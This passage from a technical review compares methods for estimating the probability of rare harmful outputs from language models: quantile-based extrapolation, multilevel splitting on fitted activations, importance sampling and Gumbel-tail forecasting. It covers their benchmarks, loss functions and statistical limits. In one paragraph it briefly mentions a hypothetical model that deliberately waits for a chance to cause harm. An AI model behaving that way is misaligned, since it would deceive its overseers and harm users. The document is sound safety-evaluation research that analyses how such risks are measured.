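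The successful example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² such pairs up to N, which grows without limit as N increases. For N = 1 billion, this formula gives 2.3 million pairs, and the true count is 3.4 million.

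Presuming independence fails when estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. Filling the 81 cells at random gives each row, column or box a probability of 9!/9⁹, or about 1 in 1,070, of containing all nine digits. Treating all 27 requirements as independent gives an estimate of 0.00003 valid grids, when there are about 7 × 10²¹. A more careful version starts from grids in which all nine boxes are correct and treats only the rows and columns as independent. Its estimate of 15,218 is still too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. QLD presumes independence only once, so its errors do not multiply in this way, but that presumption can still cause a large error in the tail.

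Whitening makes a and b uncorrelated, which rules out a linear relationship between them but doesn't guarantee that they are independent. Uncorrelated parts would also be independent if the activations were jointly normal, but Parulekar and Liu point out that the heavy tails and outliers in real activations can survive whitening. Some invented cases, simpler than any language model, show what happens to the estimate when they do.

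Suppose that a and b are independent standard normal numbers multiplied by the same random scale, which is 1 with probability 0.99 and 4 otherwise. They are uncorrelated because their signs are independent, but they tend to be large in magnitude together because they share the scale. The event of interest, a + b > 12, happens almost only when the scale is 4, and its true probability is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴. Recombination draws a and b from different samples, so a large a is usually paired with an ordinary b, and the estimate is about 4 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of the true probability.

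The error depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of 4, recombination gives an estimate 19% too high. At 20, the true value is about 60 times the estimate, and this ratio approaches 100 as the threshold rises further. An evaluator who checked the method only on events common enough to count would see a small overestimate and have no warning of the large underestimate at higher thresholds.

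The same shared scale can also make the estimate of a rare event too high. Suppose the event is now that a exceeds 6 while b stays between −1 and 1. This is closer to the condition for producing a target token, whose logit must rise sharply while its rivals' logits do not. The event's true probability is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, because inputs that produce such large values of a usually produce large values of b as well. Recombination pairs these values of a with ordinary values of b and gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, more than three times the true value. The overestimates that Parulekar and Liu found when they tested QLD on rare tokens may have a similar cause.

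Recombination can even give a positive probability to something impossible. For example, if points are spread evenly around a circle of radius √2, with a and b as their horizontal and vertical coordinates, each coordinate has variance one and the two are uncorrelated. On the circle, a + b never exceeds 2, but it does in about a tenth of recombined pairs, because recombination can pair the a of a point near the far right with the b of a point near the top. More samples would not help, because the estimate would converge to about one tenth instead of zero.

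### QLD against importance sampling

The table gives the average Itakura–Saito loss over the eight input distributions, after calibration. A lower loss is better. The two importance-sampling methods are ITGIS, which changes the probability of each input token separately, and MHIS, which takes a random walk through whole inputs.

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
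| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD does clearly better than the constant and GLD, but worse than both importance-sampling methods at every model size. Its lead over the constant shrinks from 0.80 on the one-layer model to 0.46 on the four-layer model, while MHIS's lead grows. Wu and Hilton also measured squared error on a log scale, which is easier to interpret. By that measure, estimates on the four-layer model were typically off by a factor of about 14 for the constant, 9 for QLD and 5 for MHIS.

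The averages hide large differences between input distributions. On the four-layer model, QLD did well on random English words, with a loss of 1.57 against 2.70 for the constant. On hexadecimal strings, run-together Python names and the "A for, R for" prompts, it barely beat the constant and did worse than GLD. QLD had the lowest loss in one of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, Spanish word pieces on the one-layer model.

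Independence might fail on the "A for" prompts, for example. Each prompt ends with a random letter and "for", and a model that has picked up the pattern should favour words that start with that letter. Its activations would then fall into groups, one for each letter, and QLD would combine the a of one group with the b of another. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have checked whether the activations form such groups.

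The comparison was unfair to QLD in one respect, because QLD used the same 65,536 activations for all the targets of an input distribution, whereas ITGIS and MHIS needed new samples for each target. For 256 targets, ITGIS needed nearly 17 million model runs and MHIS about 25 million, and both methods also had to compute gradients. However, ARC says more advanced sampling methods might have outperformed ITGIS and MHIS, and that the researchers did not try them because they were more interested in methods like QLD.

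When Wu and Hilton ran QLD with many more samples, its performance improved but levelled off below that of the importance-sampling methods. They give no figures for these runs, but their explanation is convincing. An uneven split between a and b adds noise, which disappears with enough samples. The remaining error comes from treating a and b as independent, which they are not in the real distribution of activations. Calibration would have removed any error common to all the target tokens, such as estimates that were always five times too high. The error at the plateau must therefore vary from token to token, which makes it hard to correct without knowing the true probabilities.

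### A negative result or a proof of concept

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, discusses the experiments in a post also titled *Low probability estimation*. He likes the paper but calls it "a negative result for our methods". ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its research.

Wu and Hilton describe QLD as an early proof of concept. They argue that methods of this kind have an advantage when nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, a case their benchmark did not include. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input.

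A smaller version of this example shows how recombination could succeed where search fails. Let the event be that the hash begins with 30 zeros, which has a probability of 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. No known method of finding such an input is much better than trying inputs one after another, so a search with 65,536 attempts will almost certainly fail. Now split the 30 bits into two halves of 15. Each half is all zeros with probability 2⁻¹⁵, so on average two of the 65,536 samples will have a first half of zeros and two will have a second half of zeros. Pairing every first half with every second half gives about four successes among 2³² pairs, and 4/2³² is exactly 2⁻³⁰. (In about a quarter of such experiments, one of the halves never comes up as all zeros and the estimate is zero.)

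Pairing two halves would be hopeless for estimating the probability of one particular 256-bit hash, because that probability is 2⁻²⁵⁶. The evaluator could still estimate it by observing that each bit is 1 about half the time and multiplying 256 factors of 1/2. So the SHA-256 argument supports the presumption of independence more than it supports QLD.

The SHA-256 example is also unusually favourable, because cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that its output bits would look unrelated, whereas nobody trains language models to have unrelated activation components. The plateau is direct evidence that QLD's two parts are related in Wu and Hilton's models. The benchmark also could not show QLD succeeding where search is impossible, since every target had already come up at least five times in 4.3 billion random inputs. Parulekar and Liu report that importance sampling often found no triggering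 input for the rarest of these targets and returned zero, but it failed within a limited budget, whereas search in the SHA-256 example is impossible. Wu and Hilton's claim that extrapolation can work where search cannot is sound in theory, but no experiment has yet shown it for a trained language model.

Wu and Hilton also favour continuing with such methods because a good estimate could become a training target. Developers could adjust the model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding bad inputs and training on them, which developers already do in adversarial training. Extrapolation would offer something new, because it could lower the probability of behaviours that nobody had managed to trigger. QLD would first have to be modified, since its estimate is a count of pairs and changes in jumps, while the usual training methods need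 a quantity that changes smoothly.

Matolcsi thinks this use is more promising than treating the estimates as accurate, and that even much simpler tools might be worth trying. But he warns that the estimate would have to be very reliable, because otherwise training could lower it without lowering the risk. With QLD, for instance, training might change how a and b depend on each other, which would change the true probability but not the estimate.

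He is much more doubtful about estimating the probabilities themselves for realistic behaviour. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, when sent ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words ending in "I want to kill you". A story could reach that ending in many unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. The benchmark avoids this difficulty because its outputs are single tokens.

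Matolcsi's objection to the presumption of independence itself is that properties of the inputs may be correlated. Hilton describes how the kind of algorithm ARC hopes to build might find three neurons that each detect some detail of the input, and determine that the model would do something catastrophic if all three fired at once. Even if the three never fired together in testing, the algorithm could estimate the probability of this by multiplying their separate frequencies. Matolcsi imagines a model that misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears twice in 10,000 prompts, assuming independence gives a probability of (2/10,000)³, or 8 × 10⁻¹². But unkind prompts may well be untrue more often than others. If the three properties always occurred together, the real probability would be 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher.

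That correlation comes from the people who write the prompts, so analysing the model alone is not certain to reveal it. According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts this. It holds that if the model has learned the correlation, a good method should find it in the weights, and that otherwise the estimate need not include information the model lacks. Matolcsi considers this reasonable for the danger that most concerns ARC, a model that deliberately waits for an opportunity to cause harm. For ordinary misbehaviour, he thinks it leaves the method with little use, because a model usually has no information about how often users will trigger the behaviour.

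## A heavy-tailed model of the activations

QLD recombines real activations without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Parulekar and Liu instead fit a Student-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail than the normal. Their estimator, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), searches the fitted distribution step by step for activations that would make the model output the target token. On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, whether GA-AMLS beat QLD depended on the scoring method.

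### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel splitting replaces one rare event with a chain of likelier ones. Suppose an evaluator wants the probability that a score exceeds 60. One draw in ten exceeds 10, one in ten of those exceeds 20, and so on. The probability of passing all six levels is then

1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 10⁻⁶.

The evaluator starts with 1,000 random draws, called particles, and keeps the hundred or so that score above 10. They copy the survivors until there are 1,000 particles again, which leaves only about a hundred different ones. To make the copies differ, they move each particle at random many times, rejecting any move that takes its score below 10. After enough moves, the population resembles 1,000 fresh draws from the region above 10, and the evaluator can count how many exceed 20. If the particles spread out perfectly at every level, the final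 estimate has an error of about 23%. Plain sampling would need more than 18 million draws to match that error.

In the adaptive version, the evaluator sets each threshold at a chosen percentile of the current scores instead of fixing the thresholds in advance. *Interpretable Causal Discovery via Causal-Effect Constraints* (2026), which applies the technique to an unrelated problem, cites a 1951 paper by Kahn and Harris for multilevel splitting. Webb and colleagues used the adaptive version on image classifiers in 2019, moving the particles through the space of images. Text is harder to move through because words can't be adjusted slightly the way pixels can. Parulekar and Liu therefore move activations, which can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

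They run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the last activation before LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations to a standard size. They whiten these activations and draw 2,000 as the starting particles. A particle's score is the target token's logit minus the largest other logit, so the target is the top token when the score is above zero. Each level's threshold is the 60th percentile of the current scores, which leaves about 40% of the particles. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ then takes about 13 levels, and estimating one of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23.

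The moves follow a fitted distribution, which gives each of the 512 whitened coordinates its own independent Student-t curve:

π(u) = t₅(u₁) × t₅(u₂) × … × t₅(u₅₁₂).

In the published pseudocode, all 512 curves have centre 0, scale 1 and 5 degrees of freedom. The recorded activations therefore affect the fitted distribution only through their mean and covariance. A Student-t with these settings has variance 5/3, while whitened activations have variance 1, so the fitted distribution is somewhat too wide.

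To move a particle u, the algorithm proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where h is a step size and ξ is standard normal noise. If u′ scores below the current threshold, the algorithm rejects it. Otherwise it accepts u′ with a probability that makes the particles visit each part of the allowed region in proportion to π. Each particle makes 900 such attempts per level.

The gradient in this formula is of the fitted distribution, not the score. It pulls particles back towards typical activations, and only the rising thresholds drive them towards the target token. For one coordinate, the Student-t's pull is 6u/(5 + u²), compared with u for a normal distribution. Both are 1 at u = 1, but at u = 10 the Student-t's pull is 0.57 and the normal's is 10, so particles can stay much further out under the Student-t.

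### The tail of the fitted distribution

GA-AMLS estimates how often the target would win if activations followed π. The particles start at real activations, but only the first level uses these, and every later factor describes the fitted distribution. If π has the wrong tail, more particles and longer runs will make the estimate more precise but won't correct the resulting error.

In the splitting method of Liu and colleagues, by contrast, every fragment comes from the language model itself. They prove that their estimate is unbiased however they group the fragments, though a poor grouping makes it noisier. GA-AMLS has a similar guarantee, but only for the fitted distribution, and its particles may reach activations that no text could produce.

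Like QLD, GA-AMLS relies on independence, but among all 512 coordinates rather than between two parts. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge in a footnote that their method "does not eliminate the independence or prior-mismatch concern" (their "prior" is the fitted distribution), but argue that it at least makes the approximation explicit and replaceable.

Independence between coordinates also makes the tails lighter along directions that combine many of them. The fitted distribution puts 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ of its probability more than six standard deviations above the mean along a single coordinate, but only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ along a direction that weights all 512 coordinates equally. This is because independent extreme values rarely coincide and the sum of many coordinates is close to normal. The directions that get heavy tails therefore depend on which matrix is used to whiten the data. Many matrices would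 work, differing by a rotation of the axes, and the data provide no basis for choosing one.

A multivariate Student-t avoids this problem. It describes a normal vector whose entries are all multiplied by the same random factor, much like the shared scale in the invented example used to test QLD. *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) notes that the distribution is the same after any rotation, so its tail is equally heavy in every direction.

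### How heavy the tails are

Studies of larger models give mixed support for the Student-t. *Learning from Students* (2024) found that it fitted activations better than a normal distribution did, typically with single-digit degrees of freedom. The average was 5.9 for OPT-1B and 4.5 for BLOOM-7B. But in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models* (2024), histograms for Llama-3-8B looked roughly normal for activations entering each attention or MLP block and Laplacian for those inside the blocks, with some heavy-tailed outliers.

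We can learn little from either result about events with probability 10⁻⁹. *Learning from Students* measured fit by the largest gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which usually occurs near the centre of the distribution, and a histogram also shows mainly the centre. Both studies also looked at coordinates one at a time, but the probability of a rare token depends on how hundreds of them behave together.

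Parulekar and Liu have more direct evidence, because they compared distributions by how accurate the resulting estimates were. They tuned GA-AMLS on 100 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which occur often enough to count. Versions with a normal distribution had a median of 5.12 times the tuning loss of matching versions with a Student-t distribution. The gradient mattered less, since moves without it had a median of 2.10 times the loss of moves with it, despite twice as many attempts.

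They then varied the tail on rarer tokens, using the two-layer model and 12 targets from each of three input distributions. They counted an estimate as collapsed if it was at least 1,000 times too low. On hexadecimal strings, the collapse rates were:

| Fitted distribution | Collapsed estimates |
|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
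| Normal | 92% |

The tail made much less difference on Python tokens ending in a colon or on English words. A multivariate Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom also reduced the hexadecimal rate from 8% to zero.

The normal distribution failed on 11 of the 12 hexadecimal targets, which is good evidence against it. The evidence for the multivariate version is weak, because 8% of 12 targets is a single token. The test also counts only underestimates, so a distribution with far too heavy tails would pass, and the test cannot show that 3 degrees of freedom would be more accurate than 5.

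Parulekar and Liu found no sign of the other possible cause of bad estimates, which was that particles moved too slowly during the search. The algorithm accepted moves at close to the intended rate of 57%, even in runs whose estimates ended far too low. In the runs they examined, a particle's score stopped depending on its earlier value within about 9 to 13 moves, out of 900 per level. They therefore attribute the worst underestimates mainly to the fitted distribution.

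When GA-AMLS and QLD were each run five times on each of 264 targets, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the logarithm of the error. Nearly all the variance came from differences between tokens. Repeating GA-AMLS five times would therefore usually give almost the same estimate each time, even if that estimate was 1,000 times too low.

### Scoring without the answers

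Parulekar and Liu object to the calibration that Wu and Hilton used to keep the Itakura–Saito loss finite when an estimate was zero. Any benchmark uses the true probabilities to score the estimates, but Wu and Hilton also used them to improve the estimates before scoring, which nobody could do for a real risk.

The objection is sound, though calibrated and raw scores measure different things. Calibration removes any error common to all tokens, so a calibrated score measures how much information the estimates contain. A raw score also counts that common error, which would mislead anyone who used the estimates uncorrected.

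To score raw estimates, Parulekar and Liu propose the Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss. With p for the true probability and q for the estimate, it is

loss = p^(α − 2 − γ) × ∫ from p to q of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up penalties between the truth and the estimate. The asymmetry parameter α sets how fast the penalties grow as the probability approaches zero, so a larger α penalises underestimates more. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q is zero. The factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of q to p, unless the user sets γ above zero to give rarer events more weight.

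Setting α = 2, with γ and ε at zero, gives exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5 the loss is symmetric and simplifies to 2(√m + 1/√m − 2), where m = q/p. With γ and ε at zero, some typical values are:

| Estimate | α = 1.5 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 | 40.5 |
| 100 times too high | 16.2 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 100 times too low | 16.2 | 94 | 4,900 |

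For a catastrophic-risk audit, Parulekar and Liu suggest an α between 3 and 6. That range seems too high. At α = 3, the penalty for an overestimate never exceeds 0.5, which is also the penalty for an estimate of half the true value. A method that gave every event a probability of 100% would therefore score better than one whose estimates were always a third of the true value.

The choice of α also affects what an uncertain evaluator should report. Suppose they think p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶. With γ at zero and ε negligible, they minimise their expected loss by reporting 10⁻⁷ at α = 1.5, 5 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 2, and 9.9 × 10⁻⁷ at α = 3. Only the report at α = 2 is the expected value of p. Because the factor in front of the loss depends on p, reporting the expected value is optimal under uncertainty only when α = 2 + γ. Parulekar and Liu describe SPB as a proper scoring rule, and reporting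 the true value does minimise the loss when p is known.

### The rankings reverse

The average SPB losses over the eight input distributions, with γ at zero, were:

| | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 |
| QLD, α = 1.5 | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 |
| GA-AMLS, α = 2 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD, α = 2 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |

At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS clearly beats QLD on the one- and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. It also beats QLD at all three sizes on squared log error, which treats overestimates and underestimates alike. At α = 2, QLD wins at every size by a wide margin.

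QLD does well at α = 2 because it usually overestimates. On the one-layer model, its α = 2 loss was between 3.8 and 6.2 for every input distribution except hexadecimal strings. Estimates that were always about 120 to 1,270 times too high would give the same losses. The bias is worst for the rarest tokens. At α = 1.5, QLD's average loss on the one-layer model was 139 for tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times in the 4.3 billion reference runs, and 14 for those that appeared at least 2,000 times. These losses correspond to constant errors by factors of about 5,000 and 80.

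GA-AMLS's estimates centre more closely on the truth but vary more from token to token, and some fall far below it. With an α of 2, these underestimates produce large losses. Even an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion event would produce a loss of only about 20, so average losses in the hundreds or thousands must come from underestimates. QLD also makes such underestimates, and nearly all of its average loss of 857 on the four-layer model comes from hexadecimal strings.

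Hexadecimal strings also explain why GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie on the two-layer model at α = 1.5. On those strings, GA-AMLS had a loss of 273 and QLD had a loss of 66. Without them, the average loss would be 19 for GA-AMLS and 52 for QLD.

Wu and Hilton saw no such reversal when they scored their methods by both Itakura–Saito loss and squared log error, but they had calibrated the methods separately for each loss. The disagreement between losses in the newer results comes largely from bias, so calibration would probably shrink it.

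Importance sampling also falls from first place to last without calibration. At α = 1.5, its two versions had average losses between 225 and 707, mainly because they often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The penalty for a zero depends on ε, and these losses fall steeply as ε grows. The comparison between GA-AMLS and QLD depends less on ε. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, GA-AMLS stayed ahead at α = 1.5 on the one- and four-layer models. QLD stayed ahead at α = 2 except at some of the smallest values of ε.

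They also fixed a bug in how the public QLD code searches for the shortest vector that produces the target token. The fix improved QLD's results, so QLD works somewhat better than the original benchmark indicated.

Noise in the reference probabilities of the rarest tokens could have distorted the comparison, so Parulekar and Liu repeated it without tokens that had appeared fewer than 20 times, and again without those that had appeared fewer than 50 times. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS then no longer beat QLD on every model. However, noise does not explain its advantage on rare tokens, because among tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, whose reference values are uncertain by at most 14%, its losses were 16, 21 and 12 on the three models, compared with 73, 51 and 45 for QLD. QLD did better only on the most common tokens, those with at least 2,000 appearances, in the two- and four-layer models.

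The comparison leaves out the constant baseline that Wu and Hilton used, which would have beaten both GA-AMLS and QLD at α = 1.5. Every target's recorded probability lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so an estimate of 10⁻⁷ for all of them is never wrong by more than a factor of 100, and its loss never exceeds 16.2. Both methods have higher average losses than that on all three models. A real evaluator would not know the range in advance, however. A few very bad estimates also dominate these averages, so the typical GA-AMLS estimate is better than its average suggests. Still, neither method's raw estimates are reliable enough to use alone.

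### Choosing between them

The choice depends first on what the estimate is for. Predicting how many incidents to expect in a billion conversations requires the expected value of p, which corresponds to α = 2 and γ = 0. An estimator that is right on average on a log scale underestimates this value. In the earlier example, where p was equally likely to be 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁶, the midpoint on a log scale was only a fifth of the expected value. GA-AMLS estimates therefore need an upward adjustment when used for this purpose, by an amount that depends on how widely their errors vary.

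QLD's overestimates offer some protection to an auditor who mainly fears missing a danger, but QLD isn't guaranteed to overestimate, since presuming independence can also make an estimate too low. An auditor could measure the bias on tokens common enough to count and divide it out of other estimates. But the bias grows with rarity, so the correction would probably be too small for the rare events that matter.

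QLD is also faster. On the two-layer model, GA-AMLS took 408 seconds per token and QLD took 1.3, once the activations were available. An evaluator with many targets could run QLD on all of them and reserve GA-AMLS for those where a false alarm would have serious consequences. Running GA-AMLS with several different tails would be worthwhile for those targets, because repeating it with the same tail gives almost no information about the error. If the estimate changes by a factor of 1,000 between 5 and 10 degrees of freedom, it depends mainly on the assumed tail.

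All of this evidence comes from single-token outputs of models with at most four layers, run on random strings of independent tokens. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether independent Student-t curves describe the activations of modern models well enough, and they present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not safety guarantees.

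## The Gumbel-tail method: a straight line through the highest elicitation scores

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues forecasts Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Unlike QLD and GA-AMLS, it needs no activations. It computes one elicitation score per query, fits a straight line to the ten highest, and extends that line. In most of their tests on Claude models, this gave better forecasts than a normal curve. But the theorem they cite does not imply that the tail is straight over the range an evaluator would use, and ten points are too few to check whether it is.

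### From ten scores to a forecast

A straight line fitted to probabilities would eventually pass 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each elicitation probability p to an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which can take any value, so that every point on the line converts back to a valid probability. A p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.22, and a p of 0.001 has a score of −1.93. For 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 the scores are −0.83, 0.37 and 4.60. The scale is compressed at the low end, where the six orders of magnitude between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻³ span only 1.1 units. A small error in a low score is therefore a large error in p.

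The evaluator scores m queries and sorts them. In a sample of 1,000, about one query in 1,000 should score as high as the top one, and about one in 100 as high as the tenth. This gives each of the ten highest scores an estimated survival probability S. By ordinary least squares, the evaluator then fits

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. At the tail quantile for n queries, S equals 1/n by definition, so the forecast score is

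−(ln n + b)/a.

(The formula printed in the paper has a minus sign before b, which contradicts the line above it.) Converting this score back to a probability gives Q(n).

Suppose the fitted line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ at 100 queries and 10⁻³ at 1,000. The corresponding values of −ln p are 9.21 and 6.91, so −ln p has shrunk by a quarter. On a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with every further factor of ten. It reaches 3.89 at 100,000 queries and 2.91 at a million, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.02 and 0.054. In general,

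−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−1/|a|),

and in this example C is 16.4 and |a| is 8. This is the power law that Jones and colleagues describe. It applies to the logarithm of the probability, not to the probability itself, which rises tenfold between 100 and 1,000 queries but only 2.6-fold between 100,000 and a million.

The same line describes how elicitation probabilities are distributed across queries. The share of queries with −ln p below some value x is proportional to x^|a|, here the eighth power of x, so halving x makes the share 2⁸, or 256, times smaller. Raising p from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² halves −ln p. If one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴, then about one in 25,600 has one above 10⁻². The forecast is right only if this eighth-power rule, estimated from queries that almost never elicit the behaviour, also holds for queries that elicit it fairly often.

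### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the quantiles to forecast three quantities. One is the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. They forecast it as Q(n), which is 0.054 for a million queries in the example. But the highest of a million random draws varies. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Even if the line is exactly right, the highest probability in the example will fall between 0.035 and 0.13 in nine deployments out of ten. Angell and colleagues use the same formula on 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times. They estimate F from 30% of the resulting queries and predict the worst case among the rest.

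Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. The evaluator forecasts it by finding the number of queries n′ at which the line reaches τ, then taking 1/n′. In the example, setting τ to 0.1 gives a frequency of one query in 6.6 million. This measure is useful when the concern is queries that routinely elicit the behaviour, rather than queries that do so by luck.

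Aggregate risk is the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues estimate it by simulation, drawing a random rank for each simulated query. If the rank falls in the top 1/m, which the evaluation sample does not cover, they take the elicitation probability from the line. Otherwise they take it from the sample.

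Aggregate risk can be high even when every query looks fairly safe. In the example with m = 1,000, the top thousandth of queries adds an average of 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ to the chance that a random query produces the behaviour. Over a million queries, we would expect about three occurrences, with a 95% chance of at least one, although the worst query probably succeeds only about one time in twenty. The other 99.9% of queries would add to this risk.

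### How much ten points can show

If the highest scores follow a straight line, 1/(−ln p) has a power-law upper tail, also called a Pareto tail. Statisticians often measure such tails with the Hill estimator, which averages how far the logarithms of the k highest values lie above the logarithm of the next highest. An elicitation score is already the logarithm of 1/(−ln p), so here the Hill estimator is the average distance of the k highest scores above the next highest. It estimates 1/|a|, the rate at which the highest scores rise with ln n.

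*Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 ways to choose how many of the highest values to use. It gives the standard result that the Hill estimator has a relative error of about 1/√k in large samples, where k is the number of values used. With ten values, the error is about 32%. In the example, an error of this size in either direction moves the forecast for a million queries from 0.054 to about 0.02 or 0.11. A 95% range, which allows for nearly twice the error, runs from 0.007 to 0.18. Both ranges assume that the tail is exactly straight and that the line's value at 1,000 queries is known.

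Least squares, which Jones and colleagues use, is less precise. *Why you should also use OLS estimation of tail exponents* (2024) gives a formula that implies an error of about 35% with ten points if the analyst fixes the line's intercept in advance. Jones and colleagues leave the intercept free, which makes the estimate less efficient in large samples.

Least squares is also biased when there are few points, and the bias depends on how the evaluator assigns survival probabilities. The ith highest of m scores can be assigned i/m, the obvious choice, or (i − 1/2)/m, which the same paper mentions as a recommendation. If ten scores from a perfectly straight tail fall exactly at their average positions, the fitted |a| is about 17% too low with i/m and about 3% too high with (i − 1/2)/m. The 17% error would raise the example's forecast for a million queries from 0.054 to about 0.09, if the line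 still passed through the same point at 1,000. Jones and colleagues do not specify which version they used, but i/m would push their forecasts upwards.

Testing more queries does not make the slope more precise if the evaluator always fits the line to the ten highest scores. Belzile and Davison explain that the number of points should grow with the sample while their share of it shrinks. With a fixed ten, only the share shrinks. A larger sample still helps because the line starts further into the tail. The ten highest scores are the top 10% of 100 queries, which is hardly a tail, but the top 1% of 1,000.

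### The theorem behind the name

The method takes its name from one of the three possible limits in the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, the central result of extreme value theory. Take the highest of n independent draws from the same distribution, subtract a number cₙ and divide by a positive number dₙ. If some choice of these numbers makes the result approach a fixed distribution as n grows (other than a single constant value), then that distribution has the form

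G(x) = exp(−(1 + ξx)^(−1/ξ)),

up to a change of location and scale. The number ξ is the shape parameter. When it is positive, the limit is a Fréchet distribution, which arises from power-law tails such as the Student-t's. When it is negative, the limit is a Weibull distribution, which arises from quantities with a fixed upper end, such as a uniform random number. When it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−exp(−x)), the Gumbel distribution.

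Many distributions have a Gumbel limit, including the normal and the Laplace, whose tails are very different. So even if we knew that elicitation scores have a Gumbel limit, we would still know little about the shape of their tail.

Jones and colleagues derive the straight line in two steps. A Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β has a survival function close to exp(−(x − μ)/β) far above its centre, so the logarithm of the survival function is nearly a straight line there, with slope −1/β. They then argue that individual scores have the same kind of tail if the highest of n scores roughly follows a Gumbel distribution, because the highest of mn scores is also the highest of m maxima, each taken over n scores.

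The line may be only roughly straight because the theorem allows the scale dₙ to change with n. For the Laplace distribution, dₙ is constant and the line is straight. For the normal distribution, dₙ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(ln n), so the log survival function keeps getting steeper. A Gumbel distribution can therefore describe the typical highest value of 1,000 normal draws quite well and still badly overestimate the chance of a much higher one. *Improving extreme value statistics* (2014) measures this error by dividing the true tail probability of the maximum by the Gumbel approximation. The ratio approaches 1 for exponential draws but falls quickly towards 0 for normal draws.

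In a standard normal distribution, one draw in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in 1,000 exceeds 3.09. Extending a straight line through these two points by three more factors of ten overestimates the one-in-a-million value, giving 5.38 instead of 4.75. Only about one draw in 27 million exceeds 5.38.

The table applies this to the worked example. The second column assumes straight-line growth in the scores, and the third assumes normally distributed scores. The two columns agree at 100 and 1,000 queries.

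| Queries | Q(n), straight line | Q(n), normal scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.0056 | 0.0043 |
| 100,000 | 0.021 | 0.012 |
| 1 million | 0.054 | 0.025 |
| 1 billion | 0.29 | 0.10 |

For normal scores, the power in the example rises from about 7 at the one-in-100 quantile to 9 at one in 1,000 and 13 at one in a million, instead of staying at eight. An evaluator with 1,000 queries could not detect this change, because the normal curve departs from the straight line by less than 0.01 units of score between the first two quantiles, while chance alone typically moves each of the ten highest scores by 0.04 to 0.16.

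The straight line and the normal curve give forecasts for a million queries that differ by only a factor of about two, but the estimated behaviour frequency depends far more on which one is used. With the threshold at 0.1, the straight line gives one query in 6.6 million and the normal curve gives one in 1.1 billion, a factor of about 160.

The log-normal baseline, which Jones and colleagues compare with the Gumbel-tail method, also assumes normal scores. (If ψ is normal, −ln p is log-normal.) It calculates the expected highest of n draws from a normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of all m scores. The bulk of the data therefore determines the tail, as it does with GLD, whereas the normal column in the table starts from two high quantiles. The baseline and the Gumbel-tail method differ both in the scores they use and in the curve they assume. When the Gumbel-tail method forecasts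 better, the reason could be that it ignores the bulk, so the result does not show that the tail is straight. The result also does not support the Gumbel limit in particular, since the baseline's normal distribution has the same limit.

### How slowly the limit arrives

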